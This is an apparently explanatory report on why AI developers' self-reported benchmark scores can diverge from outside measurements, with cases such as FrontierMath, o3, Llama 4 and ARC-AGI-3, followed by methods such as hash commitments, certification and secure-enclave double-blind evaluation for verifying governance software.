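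Governance vendors could run a better comparison on their own products. A buyer or a university could write new cases for each type of situation in the vendor's corpus, have people confirm that they are no harder than the original cases, and compare the product's scores on the two sets. Wang's six published situation types would be enough to start this for PCAA.

### Private content, public design

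Truong and colleagues argue that the choice between open and secret tests is too crude, and they divide a benchmark into content and design. Content includes the questions, correct answers, marking rule and formula for the total score. Design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. They propose keeping the content private to prevent gaming and making the design public so that people can judge the test. None of their five main examples fully does both.

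| Test | Content | Design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admission test | Private | Extensively documented, with studies of how well scores predict college grades | Written for people, who remember far less than a computer |
| Face recognition tests by NIST, a US government institute | Private, often even after the test | Published protocols and detailed reports | Limited information about the specific tasks |
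| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards for language models | Private | Broad categories published, specifics hidden | The company also sells training data |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models | New questions from users all the time | Public rules and voting data | Large developers can test many versions |
| HELM | Almost all public | Very fully documented | Models may have seen the questions |

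NIST's tests come closest to what a buyer of governance software would want. NIST holds the data, runs every vendor's software under the same conditions and publishes the results, including errors that affect some demographic groups more than others. Any vendor can take part. The tests are at least level 4 on the five-level scale, because the test cases belong to an outside body. Truong and colleagues consider NIST neutral because it has no commercial stake. If they are right, its tests are close to level 5.

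Unlike the SAT, an AI test run on the model developer's servers gives the developer every question, and the developer could keep a copy. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with GSM1k and held back a few extra questions in case the others leaked. Because of this risk, Truong and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly, as the SAT does.

Keeping test questions secret does not prevent selective reporting. According to a press report that Truong and colleagues cite, Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result.

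The proposal is least convincing about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues want to keep test content private, and they count the marking rule and the formula for the total score as content, partly because developers can optimise for Chatbot Arena's known formula. But they also list scoring criteria and scoring methods among the things a tester should publish. For governance software, publishing them is clearly better, because terms such as macro-F1 and PCAA's "severe recall" are ambiguous and a vendor reveals very little by defining its metrics.

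By this standard, PCAA has private content and a partly public design. Wang publishes the situation types and the number of cases with each label. The SAT's owners publish evidence that scores predict later performance, but Wang publishes no evidence that performance on the seeds predicts performance at a customer's company.

### What economic models imply about secrecy

Truong and colleagues argue for private test content with economic models in which a "principal" sets a test and an "agent" tries to do well on it. They take the models from research on classification and contracts and apply them to benchmarks by analogy.

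In a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the principal rewards several kinds of performance but hides how much each one counts. Suppose a tester scores governance software on leaks missed and work interrupted. If vendors knew that interruptions counted for only a tenth of the score, they might neglect them. A risk-averse vendor that does not know the weights will work on both. Hiding the weights can beat the best open scheme when the vendor also knows more than the tester about which of the two it finds easier. A related 2020 result by Braverman and Garg is that the most efficient way to classify people who may game the rules has to include some randomness. A hidden test set that keeps changing adds randomness because the same system may score differently each time.

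In other models, secrecy backfires. Ghalme and colleagues found in 2021 that hiding a rule can make its decisions less accurate if the principal does not know what the agents think the rule is. Bechavod and colleagues showed in 2022 that agents can work out a hidden rule by pooling their results, which gives an advantage to those with better-informed contacts. Truong and colleagues conclude that in most models some secrecy is preferable when the aim is to curb gaming, but acknowledge that the answer depends on the assumptions.

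In all these models, the principal hides something from the agent. A developer that tests its own software on its own corpus is both principal and agent, so it has nobody to hide the test from. The models therefore support NIST's secrecy but not Wang's.

### When the owner of the test has customers

Separating the tester from the developer is not enough if the tester depends on developers for income. Bansal and Maini made this argument against private test owners in 2025, and Truong and colleagues draw on it in discussing SEAL. Scale AI sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. Even if no question leaks, the test tasks may resemble those in the data its clients bought, which would give them an advantage. The people who write the training data may also mark the test, in which case they will tend to favour models trained on their preferences.

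Outsiders cannot rule this out, because they can read neither the test nor the training data. Truong and colleagues present it as a risk and cite no measurement of its size. In principle, someone could measure it the way Scale AI's own researchers tested GSM8k, by having unconnected people write equivalent questions and checking whether the scores of Scale AI's clients drop more than those of other companies.

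Bansal and Maini's argument still allows test content to be kept private, but it requires the test's owner to be independent. The less outsiders can see of a test, the more they have to rely on that independence. NIST meets this condition better than Scale AI does, and a vendor that tests its own product does not meet it at all.

### FrontierMath's owner and its errors

FrontierMath illustrates how secrecy can hide conflicts of interest from the public and leave few people able to look for mistakes. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for it only on December 20, the day OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3. Epoch AI had agreed not to reveal the funding before then, and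 many of the mathematicians did not know about it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It received the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was then still completing. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

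OpenAI also promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. A company can keep such a promise and still run each new version of a model on the test, then choose the version that scores best. The scores will then become less reliable, as they do in Blum and Hardt's attack. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told readers that he believed OpenAI's reported score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

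In January 2026, Epoch AI found issues in two Tier 4 problems, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records. On May 11, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on June 12. The change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones (147 of 350, or 42%). For about a year and a half, readers had been comparing models on the flawed test with no way to notice the errors. The GPT-5.4 Pro results above also come from the uncorrected version.

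It is hard to say how much sooner the errors would have been found if the problems had been public. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so publication would not have guaranteed that anyone checked them. To its credit, Epoch AI looked for the errors itself and published the number. But people can also find mistakes in a public test without looking for them. While building GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues noticed that a few GSM8k problems break the rule that every answer is a positive whole number, and concluded that these were probably errors. Only Epoch AI, OpenAI and the people they chose could notice errors in FrontierMath this way.

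The balance is different for governance software because anyone who knows the policy could quickly spot a wrong label like the one in the ten-case example. Keeping the test set secret therefore prevents many more people from finding mistakes.

A developer can catch some labelling errors without publishing anything. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had a second group solve each problem without seeing the intended answer, and discarded the problem if the answers differed. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 problems written passed this check. A governance vendor could ask someone outside the company to label its cases without seeing the intended labels, and publish how often the two sets agreed. For PCAA's 24 seeds, this would probably take an afternoon.

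Zhang and colleagues also committed in advance to releasing all of GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. A vendor that retires its test cases could make the same promise. Outsiders could then eventually check the labels, and the vendor would know this while writing them.

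## Self-reported scores compared with outside measurements

Published scores sometimes closely match the results outsiders get when they repeat the test. Epoch AI compared its own results with the published scores of eight leading AI models on GPQA Diamond, a public set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each developer, it used the best-performing model it had tested itself.

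| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
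| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error. The largest result was 1.0, and only a result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have counted as significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by asking a model each question many times and submitting its most common answer.

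Only seven of these figures are self-reported. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 1.0 points if the seven measurements are independent.

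The comparison would also have missed modest inflation in most cases. The test would flag a published score only if it differed from Epoch AI's by at least about 4 points for Grok 4, or by more than 6 for Opus 4.1. If a developer had added three points to a typical score in the table, the test would have detected it about one time in five.

Repeated runs could detect smaller differences between the developer's score and Epoch AI's. The standard error for Opus 4.1 is almost exactly what the ordinary formula gives for a score of 73% on 198 questions, so it mainly reflects uncertainty about which questions ended up in the test. Because the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, this uncertainty affects both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. That leaves only the randomness in the model's answers, which repeated runs can reduce.

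The close agreement is still good evidence that these developers reported roughly what they measured. It doesn't show that the models would do as well on new science questions. GPQA's questions are public, and if a model had memorised some of them, both scores would be too high by the same amount. Public questions also give developers a reason to report accurately, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and expose an exaggerated score.

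### How the set-up changes a score

GPQA is easy to repeat because the tester needs little more than the questions, the possible answers and an instruction to the model. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that widely used testing programs word the instruction differently and use different temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. When Epoch AI tried several combinations on gpt-oss, an openly available OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

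Tests of agents leave much more room for variation. An agent needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which gives it tools and instructions and manages its work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

Outside test scores can also depend on which company runs the model. Many companies run the same open model, and Epoch AI found large differences between them. According to a chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA through the best providers and below 40% through the worst. Some providers rejected requests when traffic was heavy, and others cut answers short. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so performance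 was the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI normally removes failed requests before it publishes a score, but in this experiment it counted them as wrong answers to show how much the providers matter. A less careful outside tester might leave the failures in and then accuse a developer of inflating its score, when the cause was a bad connection. Outside testers of governance software must also decide whether to count a request as allowed, blocked or invalid if the software takes too long to answer, and each choice would give a different score.

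The developer may also know a better way to run its product. Epoch AI has tested OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions interface, but OpenAI reports that its newer interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Both figures come from the developers themselves, but they suggest that outside scores can be too low, just as developers' scores can be too high.

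### o3 and the many possible causes of one gap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had funded and that later needed extensive corrections. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI's own test of the released model, published in April 2025, gave a score closer to 10%.

Epoch AI suggests that its results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, allowed o3 more computing time, or tested it on a different selection of problems (180 instead of Epoch AI's 290). Crouse adds another possible explanation, that OpenAI tested a prerelease version of the model.

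The choice of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems include the earlier 180, those 45 answers would give a score of 15.5% even if the model failed every additional problem. The model or the way OpenAI ran it must therefore have differed too.

According to Epoch AI's Glazer, OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI measured 11% for o3-mini at its high setting, close to the lower score. Both scores may have been accurate. Glazer did not know exactly what the higher ones represented, but was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the model.

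### When the tested version is not the released one

The clearest evidence about o3's versions comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles run by the ARC Prize foundation. The foundation's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that when it tested the prerelease model, the model scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

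The settings don't match exactly, so some of the drop may come from using less computing power. ARC Prize had independently verified the December scores, but they were still a poor guide to the released product, and such verification helps buyers only if they get the model that was tested.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a similar case, except that Meta released the version it had not submitted. Its announcement, quoted by Zvi, advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by April 12, 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder also cautions that score differences between models on the site are often marginal, so a large fall in rank can exaggerate the difference in quality.

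LMArena said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for readers to inspect and changed its policies. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental". Meta did not explain that the score did not apply to the model it released.

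On GPQA, Meta's published score for Maverick was within one standard error of Epoch AI's. A developer's record on one test is therefore weak evidence about its claims on another. Version differences may be harder to notice in governance software, because a vendor can change rules or thresholds on its own servers without changing the product's name.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show that a harness can change a score even more than a new version can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model must work out by playing. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rules, under which a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline on a level earns 1% for that level.

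ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for managing long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise older parts of a conversation (compaction).

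| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

News coverage usually compared 62.7% with 99.9%. Those are the best scores with each harness, but they come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize ran both harnesses, so the tester's identity or honesty can't explain the gap.

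OpenAI had argued for such features five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI reasonably objected that its customers use these settings, so a test without them is a poor measure of the product in use.

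There are also good reasons to limit what a harness can do. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness built by hand for a particular game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the harness had supplied much of the solution. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use and that were not developed for the test, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

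The Provider Adapter seems acceptable by Chollet's criterion, since The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter uses documented features any developer can call. But The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

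For governance software, the equivalent of a harness includes the connections that supply facts about an action, such as who owns a destination. PCAA's low score for receipt completeness showed that some runtimes supply far fewer records than others. A vendor could test its software where every fact is available and sell it to a company where half of them are missing. The company could then get much worse results than the vendor reported, even though the vendor's score was correct.

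### Choosing among several results

A tester can also raise a score without changing the model, by running the same test several times and publishing the best result. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of ten runs will on average be about three points above the typical run.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, where a few developers, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several models privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons instead of 50%. The researchers then submitted several models to the real site and found that picking the highest score gave an advantage even when the models were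 identical.

A note on OpenAI's launch post for Astra discloses that scores are "the maximum at any effort", according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which the live post raised to 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the high-effort score. Selecting the best effort level could add only about three points, because all six scores with the Provider Adapter were above 96%.

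Repeated runs cannot raise the score of software that always gives the same answer to the same request, but its developer can still select the best-scoring version or threshold. With a small private corpus, this takes little effort and outsiders cannot see it. If a vendor says that it tested 20 configurations and published the best result, a buyer should expect a somewhat lower score on new cases. If the vendor publishes only the best score, the buyer cannot judge how much lower.

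### Different questions, and numbers that keep moving

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard but 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI reports both figures in the same article. The model and harness were the same, so the difference shows how much the choice of games can affect a score. It also weakens the claim that Sol beat Anthropic's Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, because Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings.

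Leaving out a few problems can also change a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of difficulties with the computing environment. A model that solved 70% of those 477 problems would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the missing 23. That range is wider than the gap between many competing models' scores.

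Some changes to reported scores have no clear cause. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that several scores changed on the day of publication and afterwards. These included scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which has 41 private problems, according to Epoch AI. Every percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41, so the GRIM test can recover the counts.

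| Model | First archived version | Later that afternoon | Following day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (40) | 97.6% (40) | 97.6% (40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.8% (36) | 78% (32) | 83% (34) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% (34) | 80.5% (33) | 83% (34) |

Fable 5.1's score fell by nearly ten points, or four problems, two of which it later regained. The counts do not show whether OpenAI corrected an error, used a different run or copied a number from another source. Forlini reports that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, so a developer's table may mix its own measurements with other people's.

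OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Some revisions helped a competitor, raising two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark. OpenAI also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level it does not sell.

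OpenAI's figure for Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Readers cannot convert these percentages into counts because the model's technical documentation doesn't give the number of test items, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini. The Next Web reports that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator. The two tests use different questions and may count hallucinations differently, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is wrong, only that a hallucination rate means little unless the test and the definition are given.

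Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates, because the model and the test settings often change in the last days before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score. This would take a governance vendor almost no effort, and a dated note such as "corrected two labels and reran version 3.1" would let a buyer tell whether the product had improved or the test had changed.

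### Tools that watch and warn

A hospital warning system is a closer comparison for software that decides what to block than models that solve puzzles are, because it monitors a stream of records and flags suspicious ones for a person to review. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, supplied hospitals with a proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre.

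Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's sepsis model ranked patients by risk. The usual measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 843 of these, a recall of 33%. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays altogether, so its precision was 12%, and the hospital would have had to review 18% of its patients.

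Michigan Medicine tested the model on its own cases, which is level 4 on the five-level scale. The cases came from about ten months of the hospital's work and included all the ordinary patients whom a test author might leave out. Michigan Medicine used Epic's software, so ISO/IEC would classify the assessment as second-party. It covers one medical centre, and other hospitals might get better or worse results. The gap could come from differences in the patients, the definition of sepsis or the moment when the model must make its prediction, and these effects can't be separated using the gap alone. Any of them could produce a gap even if Epic reported its own test accurately.

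Sellers of AI-text detectors make similar claims. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Workado had advertised 98% accuracy for a detector that scored 53% in independent testing on general-purpose text. The Workado and Epic gaps cannot be ranked by size because one is measured in accuracy and the other in area under the curve, but both products did much worse on material that their sellers had not chosen.

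### Which claims are likely to hold up

The GPQA scores agreed under favourable conditions. The questions were public, each had one accepted answer, the harness was simple and outsiders could use the same model. Each of the large disagreements lacked at least one of these conditions. People could not use the tested version of Llama 4 Maverick or the early version of o3, Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, and Epic's customers had different patients.

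This pattern is plausible but rests on few cases. Epoch AI chose its eight GPQA models by a rule, whereas o3, Llama 4 and Astra attracted attention because their numbers conflicted. Well-known failures can't be used to estimate how often published scores fail. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. Maverick helps a little to separate them, because the same developer's claims about the same model family held up on GPQA but misled people on LMArena.

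There is even less evidence for governance systems. GPQA, FrontierMath and the ARC tests do not measure whether software correctly allows or blocks an action, and the two closest examples concern sepsis and AI-written text. PCAA lacks most of the conditions that were present when self-reported scores matched outside measurements. Its cases and policy thresholds are private, its results may depend on how many facts a runtime supplies, and some of those results describe an earlier version of the system. These are reasons to expect a lower score in outside measurements, but the Epic and Astra gaps cannot be used to predict how much lower.

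A company considering such a product could copy the Michigan design on a small scale. It would collect a month of its agents' requests, have staff label a random sample without seeing the software's decisions, and run the exact version on offer with the connections it would have in daily use. The sample should be random because hand-picked dangerous requests are of little use for estimating how often the software interrupts ordinary work. If leaks are rare, the company would also need a second set of risky requests to measure recall, and should report the two results separately.

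## Testing without revealing the model or the questions

A company that tests governance software on its own agents' requests may have to send those requests to the vendor's servers. The vendor could then keep a copy and tune its product to them. If the vendor instead gave the company the software to run, the company might learn rules the vendor wants to keep secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information the other wants to protect. They point out that OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" ARC-AGI puzzles, because running the fully hidden ones on a developer's servers could expose them.

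A developer that tests its own software on its own protected corpus has a simpler problem, since it owns both. It only needs to convince outsiders that its results are accurate without showing them everything.

### Committing to the cases and opening a sample

The cheapest method uses a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern hash function, so a developer can commit to a file by publishing its hash, without showing the file itself.

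1. Before the test, the vendor puts each case in a file with its correct answer and a long random number, and publishes the hash of every file.
2. The vendor runs the test and publishes the score, along with a hash of each decision.
3. An auditor picks some cases at random, by a method that the vendor cannot predict.
4. The vendor opens the files for those cases. The auditor recalculates the hashes, compares them with the published ones and reads the cases.

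The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses. Without it, a competitor could write down a likely case, such as "publish the customer list at a public address: block", hash it and look for a match. If the corpus is large, the vendor can hash the hashes in pairs and repeat until one hash remains, which commits the vendor to every case. To open one case out of 1,024, the vendor supplies the case and ten other hashes.

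The number of cases an auditor should inspect depends on how many faults they are willing to miss. If 5% of the cases in a large corpus are faulty, the chance that 59 randomly chosen cases are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the auditor has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. In a corpus of 1,000 cases, the vendor would have to show the auditor less than 6% of them.

Small corpora are much harder to check this way. Suppose three of 24 cases are faulty and the auditor opens six. The chance that all three faulty cases are among the 18 left unopened, so that the auditor misses the problem, is (18 × 17 × 16) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22), or about 40%.

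| Cases in the corpus | Faulty cases | Cases opened | Chance of finding at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 24 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| 24 | 3 | 15 | 96% |
| 24 | 1 | 6 | 25% |
| 24 | 1 | 23 | 96% |

A vendor with as few seeds as PCAA, which has 24, would have to open most of them to give an auditor good odds, so it might as well show the auditor all of them.

The auditor can check the opened cases for wrong labels, duplicates and questions that are much easier than the vendor's description suggests, and can run the software on them to see whether it makes the decisions the vendor committed to. Everyone else can confirm when the vendor published the hashes, but has to trust the auditor about what the cases contained and whether the decisions matched.

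The vendor can still cheat in two ways. It knew the cases, so it could have tuned the software to them before publishing any hashes. It could also commit to ten corpora and later report only the one with the best score. A public register of commitments would let outsiders see the other nine.

### Letting a trusted party see everything

Economists who study confidential tax or company records have a similar problem, because journal readers cannot download the data and check the results. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon et al., 2019) describes a French solution. Researchers work on the records by logging in to the secure data centre that holds them. An agency called cascad gets access to the same records, reruns a researcher's code and compares the output with the tables in the paper. It then issues a certificate for journals and readers.

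A certifier could do the same for a governance vendor, using the vendor's full corpus and the exact software it sells. By issuing a certificate, the certifier would tell the public that an outsider got the same numbers from the real cases, which is level 3 on the five-level scale. The public would have to trust that the certifier is skilled, honest and independent of the vendor, which may be paying for the work.

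In the French arrangement, a data centre supplies the records, so a researcher cannot alter them before the certifier arrives. A vendor that stores its own corpus could alter its cases unless it had already published their hashes, so certification and published hashes work well together. The certifier will have the cases on screen, so checking the labels would add little work, and the certificate should state whether anyone checked them.

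Medical researchers sometimes send the model to the data instead. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, runs a platform called MedPerf on which hospitals test models using patient records that never leave the hospital. The developer's model then runs on somebody else's machine, where its code could be exposed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that MedPerf can now also run inside sealed computers on Google's cloud, which expose neither the patient data nor the model's code.

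### How a sealed computer shows what it ran

Engineers call such a sealed environment a secure enclave. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an enclave guarantees that the company operating the computer cannot read the data inside or secretly run a different program from the one the user asked for.

Both guarantees depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory, so an operator who removed the memory and read it would find only encrypted data.

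The user learns what the enclave is running through attestation:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control.
2. The user asks for a report and supplies a random number.
3. The enclave returns a signed report containing the hashes, the user's random number (which shows that the report is new) and a public key that the enclave has just created.
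4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, the user sends its data through a channel tied to that public key, so that only this enclave can read it.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file and hash. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person can expose this by compiling the code and publishing the mismatch. The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so users cannot check it this way and have to trust the manufacturer.

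These steps protect a user from a cloud company. A double-blind test, in which the model's owner and the tester hide their material from each other, is harder because both sides also bring secret programs. The owner's program might copy the questions and send them out, and the tester cannot read the program to check.

Trask and colleagues address this by breaking programs into very small operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. The operations come from open-source libraries, reveal no trade secrets and cannot send data anywhere. The owner blacks out the sensitive parts of its code, and software in the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations on an approved list. The tester can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

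### The double-blind pilot

On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google had tried this on a proprietary model. Trask and colleagues identify it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. OpenMined, a nonprofit, provided PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. Two organisations tested the model separately:

- AVERI used questions from MLCommons. Fortune (2026) describes AVERI as a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.
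- The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, which try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran an earlier trial of the method in 2024, using the public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues report that the sample had five rows.

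In 2026, AVERI took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one party rents the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other special powers. Both parties ask for the signed hashes, upload their material and review each other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both approve, and releases the results to whichever party they chose in advance.

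The standard design returns only aggregate metrics. In this pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff evaluated them. Because they saw the questions and answers together, they could notice a badly written question. But the enclave's signature covers only how the model produced its answers, so anyone relying on a score would also have to trust AVERI's marking.

Trask and colleagues do not report a score, the number of questions or what the pilot cost. They put the slowdown from encryption below 5%, citing a 2023 article by the chip maker NVIDIA rather than their own measurement. They consider the main burden to be the time people now spend on legal agreements and code review. The pilot is good evidence that organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but it gives the public no information about how safely Gemini behaved.

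The pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these processors just to hold its parameters. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of connected enclaves as the next step. Enclaves without such processors are more limited. In conference slides published by USENIX, Google engineers report running a model with four billion parameters on ordinary processors inside enclaves, and describe speed and memory as a significant challenge above 20 billion parameters.

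Governance software like PCAA should be small enough to run in a sealed enclave, since its speed suggests ordinary code without a large model. But such software looks up facts about each action from outside sources, and an enclave restricts outside connections. A tester would have to load recorded facts in advance, which would test the software's decisions but not the connections it depends on at a customer's company.

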